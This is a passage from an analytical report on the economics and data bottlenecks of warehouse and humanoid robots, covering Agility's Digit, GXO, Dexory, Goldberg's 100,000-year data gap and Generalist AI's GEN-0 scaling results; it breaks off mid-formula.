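Agility's prices make it possible to estimate how long a warehouse would take to recover the cost of a robot. Suppose a worker costs the warehouse $25 an hour, including taxes and benefits, and there are always totes to move. The warehouse buys a Digit v5 for $220,000 at the start and $36,000 a year after that. It pays no interest, and nobody has to supervise the robot. Agility assumes that a robot lasts five years.

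A robot that works two eight-hour shifts on 250 days a year works 4,000 hours. If it is as fast as a person, it replaces $100,000 of labour a year. After maintenance, the warehouse saves $64,000 a year and recovers the $220,000 in about 3.4 years. The table shows the same calculation for other working hours, and for a robot that does only 60% as much per hour as a person.

| Robot's working time per year | Payback at human speed | Payback at 60% of human speed |
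|---|---|---|
| 2,000 hours (one shift) | 16 years | never |
| 4,000 hours (two shifts) | 3.4 years | 9 years |
| 7,000 hours (20 hours a day, 350 days) | 1.6 years | 3.2 years |

A Digit that works only one shift is therefore a bad purchase even if it is as fast as a person, but a slow one can be worth buying if it runs nearly all the time. The payback period for two shifts at human speed is 3.4 years. It falls to about two years if wages are $35 an hour, and rises to 4.1 years if a worker has to spend six minutes of every hour dealing with the robot.

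Renting is harder to justify at these prices. With the deployment fee spread over five years, a rented robot costs $107,000 a year, so it has to do about 4,300 hours of work at human speed each year to break even. In return, Agility bears the risk that the robot breaks down or becomes obsolete. Many customers may think that is worth paying for because robot makers replace their models so quickly.

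The most doubtful assumption is that the robot will last five years. A Digit working 7,000 hours a year would run for 35,000 hours in that time, more than half of what all Digits have logged at customers' sites. Agility can't yet know from experience whether one robot will last that long.

### What GXO hopes to gain

Patrick Kelleher, GXO's chief executive, told analysts on an earnings call that humanoids had not yet produced a clear return on investment, according to 商傳媒's *物流巨頭GXO擴大自動化 擬引進千台人形機器人* (2026). Koetsier (2026) writes slightly more mildly in *GXO Doubles Down On Humanoids* that GXO hasn't seen the full return yet. GXO has run more than 45 humanoid pilots, so it has had many chances to find a profitable use. One reason may be that people still have to correct the robots' mistakes and check the quality of their work, which is among the limits Kelleher describes in warehouseautomation.ca's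 *GXO CEO Patrick Kelleher*.

In November 2026, GXO announced a plan with the American humanoid maker Apptronik. From 2027, the companies will test Apptronik's robot, Apollo, in working warehouses on tasks such as picking, packing and sorting goods. If Apollo meets agreed targets for productivity and safety, they intend to deploy up to 1,000 of the robots over four years, starting in North America in late 2027 (Robotics & Automation News, *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots*, 2026). GXO is also expanding its trials with another maker, Reflex Robotics.

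The Apptronik agreement is a letter of intent, so it shows what GXO hopes to do more than what it will spend. If the trials go badly, GXO can stop, having paid for little more than the trials. Even 1,000 robots would be a small addition for a company that expected to have nearly 20,000 robots of other kinds at work by the end of 2026, according to GXO's *Fourth quarter and full year 2025 earnings call* (2026). Encouragingly, Apollo reached 96% of the human benchmark in warehouse tests such as collecting the parts of a set, 商傳媒 reports, but these tests don't show how the robot would do over a whole shift.

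GXO has good reasons to keep testing robots before they pay for themselves. About a quarter of warehouse workers leave each year, and Kelleher said in *GXO CEO* (Brady, 2026) that the company can't find enough people. GXO's contracts can also end, so a robot that can move to another customer's warehouse is worth more to it than a conveyor bolted to the floor. It competes for those contracts partly by offering technology that its customers couldn't develop themselves, so the pilots may help it win business even if the robots lose money.

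Kelleher most wants robot makers to build better hands. He told Brady that the ideal humanoid could unload a truck and also sort lipstick, and that some humanoids in GXO's warehouses can now do the sorting. This versatility affects payback because few warehouses have enough totes to keep a robot busy for 20 hours a day. A robot that could pack orders or sort small goods when the totes ran out would work many more hours for the same price. But those jobs need the kind of manipulation that is hardest to teach robots.

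## Dexory: the claim that robots lack training data

GXO also uses Dexory's robot, which has no hands and rolls through warehouses photographing the racks without touching the goods. Two of Dexory's founders, Oana Jinga and chief executive Andrei Danescu, told Lichtenberg that physical AI is progressing slowly because robots have too little data to learn from.

### What the founders told Fortune

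When Lichtenberg asked whether physical AI was behind chatbots, Jinga answered that it was "a thousand percent lagging massively behind the digital AI". She almost certainly used "a thousand percent" in its everyday sense of "definitely". In its summary of the article, Fortune wrote that physical AI was "a thousand percent" behind, which sounds like a measurement, but there is no common scale for scoring chatbots and robots. By contrast, Goldberg's figure of 100,000 years, which the article also cites, is an estimate.

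Jinga also argued that mistakes matter more in the physical world. A chatbot's mistake stays on a screen until a person decides whether to act on it, but a robot's mistake could injure or kill somebody. This makes the data shortage harder to fix, because a robot company can't safely release a mediocre robot to millions of people and learn from how they use it, as a chatbot company can with a mediocre model.

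Danescu thinks the useful data is repetitive and boring. Anyone can walk into a warehouse with a head-mounted camera and record what is there, he said, but unless they do it every day in the same way, they will struggle to understand how the operation changes. Dexory's robots collect this kind of repetitive data.

### How Dexory's system works

The company started in 2015 as BotsAndUs. It worked on a home security robot and then on one that scanned shop shelves before it settled on warehouses, according to Dynamo's *Scaling Physical AI to Deliver a Sentient Supply Chain* (2026).

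The basic problem for Dexory's customers is that their stock records become inaccurate. A worker puts a box in the wrong place, and the computer still lists it in the right one. For decades warehouses checked their stock just twice a year, so such errors could stay hidden for months, according to PYMNTS's *Physical AI Rewrites the Economics of the Backorder* (2026). In the meantime the company might accept orders for goods it couldn't find.

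Dexory first maps the building in 3D. Fine-tuning the map takes a few weeks, and the customer typically has a working system in less than a month, according to Automated Warehouse's *Dexory secures $165M to accelerate global expansion, application of AI*. The robot then drives along the aisles with a telescopic tower, which extends to scan a whole rack in one pass and retracts to fit through doors. It scans up to 10,000 storage locations an hour using cameras and lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light, according to Automated Warehouse's *ODW Logistics deploys Dexory’s inventory scanning robot at Columbus facility*. The model Dexory launched in February 2026 reaches 60 feet (18 metres), up from 40 feet for the previous one.

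The company's software, DexoryView, reads the barcodes and places every pallet in a digital twin, a live on-screen copy of the warehouse. Customers pay a subscription and mostly use the software.

CFi.CN's *人形机器人吸金近120亿 物理AI数据鸿沟成最大瓶颈* (2026) recounts one of the founders' examples, a pallet high in a rack at a pet-food warehouse that was 3 centimetres out of place. From 60 feet below, 3 centimetres looks about as wide as a millimetre at arm's length, so a person on the floor would almost certainly miss it. The tower brings the robot's sensors much closer. Dexory's software also checks the images from each scan for unstable goods, broken pallets and damaged racking, according to A3's *Dexory boosts warehouse intelligence with next-generation autonomous robot* (2026). After an alert, someone has to fix the pallet with a forklift.

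The founders believe that finding the pallet early prevented a possible collapse. That is hard to know, because the pallet wasn't left in place and pallets often overhang their supports by a few centimetres. But the robot was already passing, so the check took little extra effort.

By Jinga's own distinction, this product is closer to a chatbot than to a humanoid. If the software flags a safe pallet, a worker wastes a few minutes checking it. The robot could still run into someone, and Dexory has adopted Nvidia's Halos safety system, as Agility did.

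### Customers, sites and funding

Besides GXO, Dexory's customers include the logistics companies Maersk and DHL, the carmaker Stellantis and GE Appliances. Their results seem good, though the published figures come from Dexory and its customers. At the French furniture retailer Vente-unique.com, the share of correct stock records rose from 92% to 98% in a three-day test and later reached 99.9%, according to Dexory's *whats next for digital twins*. In a warehouse with 20,000 locations, that would cut the number of wrong records from 1,600 to 20.

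Another customer, DCL Logistics, saves 16 hours of labour a day, according to Robotics 24/7's *DexoryView deployed for DCL Logistics*. Over 250 working days that comes to 4,000 hours, as much as a Digit would save by working two shifts at human speed. Dexory's robot needs no arms for this because counting stock only requires looking at it.

It is less clear how many sites Dexory has. Danescu spoke of seeing a robot "deployed across a hundred locations", but he was explaining how to judge robots and may not have been counting Dexory's sites. City AM's *Dexory auditor raises evidence concerns as robotics firm losses widen* reports that the number of active sites has kept rising and that Dexory has recorded more than a billion scans of warehouse locations.

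The billion scans allow a rough check on the number of sites. ODW Logistics' warehouse in Columbus, Ohio, has over 20,000 storage locations, according to ManufacturingTomorrow's *ODW Logistics and Raymond Storage Concepts Enhances Warehouse Performance* (2025). Scanning that many three times a week produces about 3 million scans a year. Dexory's robots have worked in live warehouses since 2023, so the company would have needed an average of roughly 100 warehouses of that size over three years to reach a billion scans, or about 45 with daily scans. Both a hundred sites and half that number are therefore plausible.

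Dexory raised $100 million in a Series C round in October 2025 and borrowed another $65 million, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Lichtenberg, citing Jinga (2026), reports in *I'm a female founder with a liberal arts degree* that the company has raised a total of $280 million in equity. This total is just over a quarter of what investors committed to Figure in a single round. Dexory's revenue is growing, but City AM reports that its losses have also widened and its auditor has raised concerns about evidence.

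### What a humanoid could learn from Dexory's data

The word "data" covers at least three things in this argument, and a humanoid would learn something different from each.

| Kind of data | What it records | What a humanoid could learn from it | Does Dexory collect it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site data | Where racks and goods are, and how this changes | Where to go and what to look for | Yes, over a billion scans |
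| Video of people working | How hands and objects move | Roughly how people do a task | It doesn't advertise any |
| Action data | What a robot or person sees, paired with the exact movements made | How to do the task itself | At most for driving |

Suppose the robot scans the pet-food warehouse three days in a row. On Monday the pallet is in place, on Tuesday it is 3 centimetres out, and on Wednesday it is back in place. A model could learn from these scans what a badly placed pallet looks like and what the rack should look like afterwards. But the scans don't show how the forklift driver lined up the forks, lifted the load and set it down again, which a robot would have to learn in order to do the job.

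Dexory's system can locate a misplaced shoe box in a fashion warehouse in 10 seconds, according to CFi.CN, but the scan can't teach a robot to pull that box out from under two others without crushing it. Clothes are even harder to handle, and a billion pictures of racks would barely help a robot learn to do it. The robotics company Sereact has put two-armed robots to work sorting returned clothes for the online retailer Zalando. Its chief executive calls returns "the hardest manipulation problem in fashion logistics", according to Popa (2026), in *Sereact’s two-armed robots start sorting Zalando returns in Europe*.

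Site data could still make a humanoid more useful. A robot that can pick up shoe boxes could use Dexory's map to find the right one without searching 20,000 locations. GXO already works with Dexory, Agility and Apptronik, so it would be an obvious company to try the combination. Engineers could also use the scans to build realistic virtual warehouses in which robots practise finding their way. But these uses mostly help with navigation and planning, and the humanoids in GXO's warehouses are limited more by what their hands can do.

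Danescu's argument for repetition has a similar limit. He is right that site data needs repetition, because a single scan can't show that a pallet is moving a centimetre a week or that certain aisles overflow before Christmas. For manipulation, repetition helps mainly when a robot has one task to learn. For example, Hugging Face's robot got much better at folding shirts after its operators all started folding them in much the same way.

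A model meant for many tasks also needs variety. Karl Pertsch, a robotics researcher, worked on Open X-Embodiment, a shared dataset to which 21 institutions contributed. In IBM's *The data gap that’s holding back robotics*, he recalls that many roboticists at the time believed they needed "larger and more diverse datasets". A manager can use the thousandth scan of an aisle to see that something has moved since yesterday, but a model would learn very little about aisles from it.

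### Dexory's interest in the claim, and the case for it

Dexory sells data, so it benefits if people believe that physical AI lacks data. Jinga told Lichtenberg that the company has taken off because it has a layer of data "that no one else has". Danescu recalled that investors and specialists used to question what such data was worth, and he now calls it the foundation for physical AI.

The weak point in this pitch is that humanoid makers mainly lack action data, while Dexory has a large supply of site data. Its founders could be right about the shortage and still have little of the data needed to fix it.

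There are good reasons to think they are right about the shortage. Pertsch says that most vision-language-action models, including those of private companies, use at least part of Open X-Embodiment, which suggests that developers can't easily get enough recordings of their own. Companies are also paying for more data. Figure paid people $15 million to film themselves after failing to find good enough data to buy. XDOF, a startup that builds tools and pipelines for collecting robot training data, has raised $70 million and has 20 customers, including major AI labs, according to PulseAugur's *XDOF raises $70M for robot training data infrastructure*. Like Dexory, XDOF has an interest in talking up the shortage, but its customers would presumably avoid the expense if they could.

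This spending doesn't prove that data is the main obstacle, and Wang Xingxing thinks it isn't.

Dexory's software offers some indirect support for the claim. The company added Cosmos, a foundation model from Nvidia, to recognise more kinds of damage and disorder in the racks, according to Dexory's *Press releases*. A general model can help with this because there are plenty of pictures of boxes and torn plastic wrap to learn from, whereas there are few recordings of robots handling them. This may partly explain why robots that only look at goods have been at work for years while most humanoids that handle them are still being tested. Looking is also easier than handling, and mistakes in it do less harm.

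### Demonstrations and long deployments

Danescu told Lichtenberg that anyone can put together a demonstration, and that even his 60-foot robot could do a little dance for visitors. He would rather people went to see a robot that has worked at a hundred sites for a year or two.

He has a point, because a company can film ten attempts and publish the best one, which makes a robot that succeeds one time in ten look flawless. Even if robots at a hundred sites each do 500 tasks a day and succeed 99% of the time, between them they will fail 500 times a day, and somebody has to deal with each failure. A year of work also exposes worn motors and dirty sensors, and it gives customers time to decide whether to renew.

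Some robots with arms have passed a test of this kind. Boston Dynamics' Stretch robots have unloaded more than 50 million boxes at customers' sites and now handle about 800,000 a week, according to Robotics & Automation News' *Boston Dynamics says its Stretch robots have autonomously unloaded 50 million boxes* (2026). The fleet unloads about as many boxes in a day as Digit moved totes in Georgia in 28 months. No humanoid maker has published a work record close to that. Dexory's older robots may well pass too, but its 60-foot model can't have passed yet, because it had been on sale for less than ten months when Danescu spoke.

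Danescu's test favors robots that do easy jobs. Ten years of faultless rack scanning wouldn't show whether a robot could fold a towel. A demonstration sometimes can, since even one genuine success shows that a task is possible. His standard is right for a warehouse manager deciding whether to buy a robot this year, but a researcher who wants to know whether a new training method works needs trials on unfamiliar objects, with every failure counted.

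Long deployments also produce data, though only about the work the robot does. Walden Robotics builds factory robots that keep learning on the job and ask for help, according to *Data centers to factory floors* (Stevens, 2026). If a hundred robots that handle goods each worked 4,000 hours a year and recorded it all, they would produce 400,000 hours of action data a year, about 3,000 times as much as Hugging Face's first set of shirt demonstrations. But customers will only take on a hundred such robots once they work reasonably well, and the makers need data to get them that far.

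## Ken Goldberg's estimate of a 100,000-year data gap

The best-known number for the shortage that Dexory's founders describe comes from Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at Berkeley. In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"*, an August 2025 editorial in *Science Robotics*, Goldberg (2025) estimated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train one large AI model. The largest reported robot dataset collected by teleoperation held about one year of recordings.

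### From tokens to years

Goldberg cites a 2024 post by Kevin Black of Physical Intelligence and doesn't explain the conversion himself, but the text part is easy to reconstruct. A language model processes text in tokens, each about three-quarters of an English word on average. If a model is trained on 15 trillion tokens, that is about 11.25 trillion words. At 250 words a minute, a person would take 45 billion minutes, or 750 million hours, to read them. A year has 8,766 hours, so that is about 86,000 years of reading without a break, or about 257,000 years at eight hours a day. Images and rounding could account for the difference between 86,000 and 100,000 years.

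With different assumptions, Sawtell-Rickson (2026), in *The Scale of Robot Training*, estimates only 100 million hours of reading, or 20,000 years. He assumes a faster reader, at 300 words a minute, who reads for nearly 14 hours a day, but his estimate is lower mainly because it covers only about 2.3 trillion tokens. Goldberg's gap therefore depends on which language model he compares robots with, and it grows whenever developers train chatbots on more text, even though this doesn't make a robot's job any harder.

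The one-year dataset is probably the one behind π0, Physical Intelligence's first foundation model. The company collected about 10,000 hours for it in a year, according to the blog post *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?*

Goldberg remarks that at this rate a general-purpose robot will be ready in 100,000 years, but he doesn't mean it as a forecast. He expects such robots to become common eventually, though he told UC Berkeley News that the breakthrough many people expect from humanoids won't come in the next ten years.

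### Four possible sources of data

Goldberg considers four ways to get action data.

| Source | How much exists | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | About one year in the largest dataset of 2025 | An hour of work gives only an hour of data |
| Simulation | As much as computers can generate | Simulators get contact between objects wrong |
| Internet video | About 35,000 years on YouTube | No motor commands or precise 3D motion |
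| Robots already at work | 22 years from one maker of parcel sorters | Most robots do one narrow job |

Even if every YouTube video showed hands at work, together they would fill only about a third of the gap. Software can roughly track hands in video, but Goldberg thinks the results are too noisy for robots to learn from, and he doesn't expect computer vision to solve this in the foreseeable future.

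World-action models partly avoid this problem, because they can learn from ordinary video first. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Action* (2026), one such model, set a record success rate on the robot benchmark RoboLab-120. The result is encouraging for training on video, although a leaderboard doesn't show how much of it is due to the video and how much to the model's design. Video may reduce the amount of action data a company has to collect, but these models still need some.

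Factories supply little useful training data, even though thousands of industrial robots already work in them around the clock. The robots' owners save little of the data, and most of it would be of little use anyway, because a robot that welds the same seam all day produces nearly identical recordings.

### How half a millimetre can drop a glass

Simulation would be the cheapest solution if it worked for manipulation. Goldberg objects that a simulation can look realistic and still be physically wrong, and that an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water.

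A robot might learn in simulation to hold a glass between two soft fingertips, each of which pushes back with 10 newtons of force per millimetre of compression. It learns to close its fingers until each tip is compressed by half a millimetre and presses with 5 newtons. If the real glass is half a millimetre narrower on each side than the simulated one, the same finger positions barely touch it and it falls. If it is wider by the same amount, the force doubles to 10 newtons, which might crush a paper cup.

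Friction can cause the same failure even if the simulated shape is perfect. If the simulated friction coefficient is 0.5, two fingertips pressing with 5 newtons each can hold up 5 newtons, which is enough for the 3.9-newton glass. If the real glass is wet and the coefficient is 0.3, they can hold up only 3 newtons, so the glass slips.

Walking tolerates small errors better. When a foot meets the floor half a millimetre lower than expected, the robot's weight still presses it down, and the controller can correct the slight tilt on the next step. Engineers can also vary the friction and the robot's weight at random during training, so that the robot learns a way of walking that suits many floors. *ConCent* (2026), a project on training robots in simulation, notes that this randomization often fails for tasks that depend on contact. One reason is that no fixed finger position suits both the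 narrow and wide versions of the glass.

Simulators model contact inaccurately, partly to save computing time. Most treat objects as rigid bodies with simplified surfaces, and leave out much of how soft materials deform and how friction changes, according to *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026). *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) points out that a robot may learn to exploit these errors. For example, it might settle on a weak grip that works only because simulated fingers stick better than real ones.

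Better software alone may not fix this. *VIRAL* (2025), a project that trains humanoids in simulation, argues that modern simulators can in principle handle soft objects and fluids, but that engineers have to tune each material to match reality. Tuning every garment, cardboard box and patch of oil could take more work than recording real robots.

It is less certain that contact is the main cause. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robot hands and their training, finds that most papers attribute the gap to a cause without measuring it. When researchers did identify a cause, it was usually in the robot's perception or its motors. A half-millimetre camera error in the glass's position can ruin the grip as easily as a simulator error in its width. If perception is the bigger problem, better cameras and touch sensors would help more than better simulated physics, and simulation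 may be closer to working than Goldberg thinks.

A little real data can also make simulation more useful. *ConCent* used a single real demonstration to set the contact forces in a simulator, then trained a robot there to pick up and insert an object. The robot did this more reliably in reality than robots trained without that step. The test covered only one insertion task, which is much simpler than working in a kitchen, but the approach needs very little recorded data.

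A video model could also replace the physics program as the simulator. Runway's *Introducing Praxis-1* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.95 between robot models' performance in the company's video model and their performance in reality. Such a simulator could help a company choose the best of several robot models. It could still be too inaccurate to train one, because it can rank the models correctly even if every simulated grip is slightly wrong.

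### Collecting data from robots that customers pay for

Goldberg would rather collect data from robots that already do useful work. To make robots good enough to sell before they have much data, he wants engineers to use what he calls "good old-fashioned engineering", meaning methods based on geometry and physics that need little or no training data.

A parcel-sorting robot could use a learned model to choose where to grasp in a heap of parcels, because nobody can write rules for every crumpled bag. Conventional software would then calculate the joint angles that bring the gripper to that spot, plan a path that avoids the side of the bin, and control the motors. Engineers could test and repair each part separately. The learned model would need data only about grasping, because the conventional software moves the arm.

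The robot then goes to work, and people help when it fails. Every attempt becomes training data, including failures and recoveries. *Teach and Grow* (2026), a proposal for a new robot-learning system, counts these among the most valuable evidence. A better robot should attract more customers, who will generate more data. Goldberg calls this a "data flywheel". In the summary of a talk, *How to Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics* (2025), he says it starts only if the first robots offer customers a real return on their investment.

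His main example is Ambi Robotics, a company he co-founded. In four years, its machines sorted more than 100 million packages and recorded 22 years of data, or about one package every seven seconds, which is a plausible pace. The machines drop a package a few times an hour. Three drops an hour would be about 0.6% of packages. Ambi has also used the data to develop machines that stack packages, a very different task from sorting.

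But Ambi collected 22 years of data in four years, which is only 5.5 years of data per year. At that rate, it would need about 18,000 years to collect Goldberg's 100,000 years of data. If it collected 5.5 years of data in the first year and doubled that amount every year, it would need about 14 years. So the flywheel can close the gap within a working lifetime only if the number of robots grows very fast. Customers would also have to use the robots for much more than sorting parcels, because a robot learns almost nothing about folding towels from sorting.

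Goldberg's other example is Waymo, whose taxis record data every day in several American cities. Staff log in remotely when a car meets something unfamiliar. Goldberg gives no hours or error rates for Waymo, and his explanation that it succeeds by combining learning with conventional engineering is secondhand. Waymo raised $16 billion in 2026, so a fleet of working robots doesn't necessarily pay for its own growth.

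Dream Labs' *Zero-Shot to New Robots* (2026) points out that cars were useful without any autonomy, so millions of people drove them and generated data. Few people would buy a humanoid that they had to steer through the housework themselves. A driver's steering and braking are also the same commands that a self-driving system has to learn. Finally, driving is mostly about avoiding contact, whereas manipulation depends on it.

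Amazon has more data from working robots than either company does. It trained DeepFleet, a group of models that predict traffic among the mobile robots in its warehouses, on millions of hours of data. A million hours is about 114 years. This supports Goldberg's argument that data accumulates quickly once robots do a paying job. But the data covers how robots move around a building, so, like Dexory's scans, it wouldn't teach a humanoid to grasp anything.

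Among humanoids, Agility's Digit comes closest to what Goldberg proposes. Its 65,000 hours of operation equal 7.4 years, about a third of Ambi's total. Their usefulness for training depends on how much of the data Agility saved, and carrying plastic bins offers little variety.

### How well the estimate holds up

Reading time is an odd unit for comparing text with movement. A person reads 15,000 words, or about 20,000 tokens, in an hour. Hugging Face's shirt-folding robot recorded 324,000 pictures and 1.7 million joint and gripper positions in the same time. If each position counted as a token, a robot could record 15 trillion tokens in about 1,000 years. The choice of unit alone can therefore change the answer a hundredfold, though counting positions doesn't give a better estimate, because an arm barely moves in a thirtieth of a second and most positions nearly repeat the one before. To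 find out how much a robot learns from an extra hour of data, researchers have to train it on different amounts and measure how its errors fall.

A robot also may not need as much data as a chatbot. Much of a chatbot's training text covers subjects such as tax law and football, which are irrelevant to folding a towel, and robot makers can start with a model that already recognizes towels. A ten-year-old child has been awake for roughly 50,000 hours, or less than six years, and can tie shoelaces and carry a glass of water. Children have brains and hands that evolved for this kind of work, so the comparison shows only that 100,000 years of practice isn't necessary in principle. The startup Generalist says its pretrained model GEN-1.5 can learn a new task from as little as 12 seconds of demonstration.

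Goldberg, by contrast, said in the UC Berkeley News interview that he expects robots to need much more data than language models because training them is much more complex. Nobody has yet built a general-purpose robot, so it's hard to rule out either view.

The estimate is least convincing as a prediction of how long collecting the data would take, because many robots can record at once. A hundred thousand years is about 877 million hours. At 2,000 hours a year each, about 438,000 teleoperated robots could record that much in one year. At $25 an hour, the operators' wages would total about $22 billion. *Maybe Data Really is All You Need*, a blog post by a roboticist, prices a complete four-armed kit based on ALOHA, a cheap teleoperation system, at a little over $30,000. Buying one for every operator would add about $13 billion.

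That $35 billion is about as much as F-Prime counted in investment in all robotics companies except Waymo in the first nine months of 2026. No robot company could afford it today, and finding enough different tasks for 438,000 people would be difficult. Still, these figures make the gap look more like a problem of money and organisation than of time. Recording people would cost even less. By November 2026, Figure's phone app was collecting about 13 years of video a day, a rate that would produce 100,000 years of video in about two decades.

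Datasets have grown quickly too. Xiaomi (2026) trained a robot model on more than 100,000 hours of manipulation, most of which people recorded without a robot by using a method based on handheld grippers. Generalist has half a million hours of manual work, and the dataset behind DYNA Robotics' Dyna-2 is about a million hours. By contrast, leading models that report their robot data used 10,000 to 20,000 hours of it, including 20,000 for LingBot-VLA, according to the survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026).

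| Dataset | Hours | Years | 100,000 years is how many times larger? | Whose movements? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 10,000 | 1.1 | 88,000 | Robots' |
| LingBot-VLA | 20,000 | 2.3 | 44,000 | Robots' |
| Xiaomi | 100,000 | 11 | 8,800 | Mostly people's |
| Generalist | 500,000 | 57 | 1,750 | Largely people's |
| Dyna-2 | 1,000,000 | 114 | 880 | Largely people's |

The gap has shrunk by a factor of about 100 since Goldberg's editorial if it is measured by the largest of these datasets. It has perhaps halved if only recordings of robots are counted, leaving out machines with one narrow job like Ambi's. Physical Intelligence may have narrowed it further, but the company says only that it used "tens of thousands of hours" of data for one of its newer models. Recordings of people are much easier to collect, so the real size of the gap depends mostly on how much robots can learn from them.

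### The debate in Science Robotics

In May 2025, Goldberg moderated a debate in Atlanta among six roboticists on whether data will "solve" robotics. *Data will solve robotics and automation* (Amato, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2025), which presents their arguments, appeared in *Science Robotics* on the same day as his editorial.

Daniela Rus and Russ Tedrake of MIT argued for data. Rus said that physics models work well in controlled settings but break down outside them, and that no one can derive a task like folding laundry from first principles. Her team records volunteers cooking, including their gaze and fingertip pressure, partly to capture rare events such as an ingredient slipping.

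Tedrake's evidence was a two-armed robot that learned to core and slice apples of different sizes and firmness. As his team added demonstrations of more tasks, the robot began to recover from mistakes in ways engineers once had to program by hand. Recovery is a known weak point of imitation learning, so this would be real progress. But MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics* gives no success rates for the apple task, so it's hard to judge how reliable the recoveries were.

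Leslie Kaelbling of MIT, Aude Billard of the Swiss university EPFL and Frank Park of Seoul National University defended mathematical models. Kaelbling warned that without them engineers risk building systems "that work, until they suddenly don't". Billard argued that real-world data is scarce and tasks vary endlessly, so more data without an underlying structure could produce brittle robots. Park added that a good model can help engineers decide which data to collect.

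Kaelbling's argument is strongest where a failure could hurt someone. A thousand successful trials can't rule out a dangerous mistake that happens once in 10,000, but a conventional controller can limit how hard the arm pushes, regardless of the learned model's output. A force limit doesn't help much with laundry, because a safe robot can still be unable to find the corner of a towel.

Animesh Garg of Georgia Tech favoured a combination. He said that when robots worked with people or other robots, those trained only on raw data struggled with unusual cases that a physics-based model could anticipate. Tedrake also thinks robotics will probably need both, and says it remains unsettled which should lead and when. An August 2026 survey, *The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models*, still treats it as an open question which problems more data can fix and which will need engineering work on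 each robot.

The two sides are closer than the title of the debate suggests. *Maybe Data Really is All You Need*, written by someone who used to prefer conventional methods, predicts that data will eventually solve robotics, but that human demonstrations will reach a limit, after which robots will have to collect data themselves. Goldberg also expects learning from data to win in the end, and wants conventional engineering mainly to get robots into use sooner.

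Goldberg and Sergey Levine, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, disagree more about how long this will take. In the interview *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*, Levine gives 2030 as his median estimate for robots that can run a household on their own. Each man has a company that would benefit if investors shared his view. It makes sense for Figure to spend over $1 billion on data and computing before it has many customers if Levine is right. But if Goldberg is right, investors may lose patience before general-purpose robots arrive, and a company that sorts parcels for paying customers would be more likely to survive until then.

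## Generalist AI: a model trained on half a million hours of manual work

In November 2025, three months after Goldberg published his estimate, the American startup Generalist AI said that robotics was "no longer limited by data". Its announcement, *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, introduced a robot foundation model trained on 270,000 hours of people handling objects. The dataset was growing by more than 10,000 hours a week.

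Pete Florence and Andy Zeng, formerly of Google DeepMind, founded Generalist in 2024 with Andrew Barry, formerly of Boston Dynamics. The company buys ordinary robot arms and sells the model that controls them, according to *Generalist*, a profile by Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies. It does not make humanoids or any other robots.

Like Dexory, Generalist stands to gain if people believe its claim. In boldstart's *GeneralistAI*, one of the company's first investors already credits the founders with having "solved the data problem".

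The claim probably means that a company can now produce as much data as it is willing to pay for, and can predict how much the extra data will improve its model. Generalist plans to spend some of its latest funding on collecting more data, which suggests it doesn't believe robots already have all they need.

### Recording people without a robot

Generalist records people doing ordinary work, such as peeling potatoes or threading bolts, while they wear what it calls "data hands". These strap onto the wrists and turn the wearer's hands into pincers like a robot's, while sensors record pictures and movements, according to FutureParty, a newsletter that quotes Forbes.

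A person wearing data hands picks up objects with two fingers, so software doesn't have to translate a five-finger grasp into a two-finger one, as it does with video of bare hands. The recording shows where the gripper was, how it was turned and how far it was open, and a robot's software can calculate the joint angles that put its own gripper in the same place.

The recordings still lack some of what teleoperation captures, including a robot's joint angles, its motor commands and how it keeps its balance. A person may also reach around a corner in a way that a given robot arm can't. Generalist describes its sensors only in general terms, so it is unclear how well the recordings capture grip force.

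Generalist says it pretrained its first two models without any robot data. Its November announcement lists robots among its collection equipment, but these may have recorded only post-training data.

### What an hour of recording costs

Generalist hasn't published its cost per recorded hour. It had raised $140 million by the time it reached half a million hours in April 2026, according to Forbes' *Generalist Is Betting Its Robot-Training Gloves Will Usher In Robotics’ ChatGPT Moment* (2026). If it had spent all of that on recording, each hour would have cost $280. The real cost must be far lower, because the money also paid for engineers and computing. At an assumed wage of $25 an hour, half a million hours would cost $12.5 million in wages.

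Most of the saving over teleoperation comes from not needing a robot. A teleoperation kit costs a little over $30,000, or about $15 per hour if used for 2,000 hours. Generalist hasn't given a price for its data hands, but a competitor, Genesis AI, makes sensor gloves for $300, according to The Next Web's *Genesis AI thinks the humanoid hype is wrong*. A pair at that price would cost 15 cents per hour over the same 2,000 hours.

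People also work faster when they can feel what they are doing. A teleoperator usually can't feel how hard the robot is gripping, sees the object from an awkward angle and has to wait for the arm to follow. If folding a shirt takes twice as long this way, an hour of wages pays for half as many folded shirts. The recordings show slow, hesitant movements, which a model trained on them will tend to copy.

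Little is known about the people who record the data, and Generalist has not said what any of them earn. The company has sent thousands of grippers to people around the world, while other operators work next to its researchers, according to The Daily Upside's *Can $2 Billion Startup Generalist AI Solve the Robot Training Conundrum?* It also collects data through several outside firms. Some wearers are given a specific task, and others can do whatever they like. Recording ten thousand hours a week would take about 250 people working full time, or 2,000 people working five hours each.

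Data collection doesn't seem to have sped up much at first. Growing from 270,000 hours to half a million in five months means adding about 10,500 hours a week, close to the rate in November 2025. Generalist says "over half a million", so the real pace may have been higher.

### GEN-0: what more data did to the error

The evidence that extra data helps predictably comes from GEN-0, the November 2025 model. Generalist tested the model on recordings not used in training and measured how far the predicted next movement was from what the person in the recording did.

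The first experiment varied the model's size, measured in parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Generalist trained versions with 1, 6 and 7 billion parameters and tested them on a long task left out of the training data. The smallest version soon stopped improving, even as it processed more data. Generalist calls this "ossification". The two larger versions kept improving, and the largest did best.

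This supports part of Wang Xingxing's argument that the models are the bigger problem, because giving more recordings to a model that is too small wastes them. But Wang was criticizing how robot models are designed, and Generalist's experiment tested only their size.

The second experiment varied the data. Generalist pretrained models on different amounts of its recordings, then post-trained each on 16 sets of tasks, including building with Lego and packing fast food. The models pretrained on more data had lower errors on all 16. For a large enough model, the results fitted a scaling law, a formula for how error falls as data grows:

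L(D) = (D_c / D)^α

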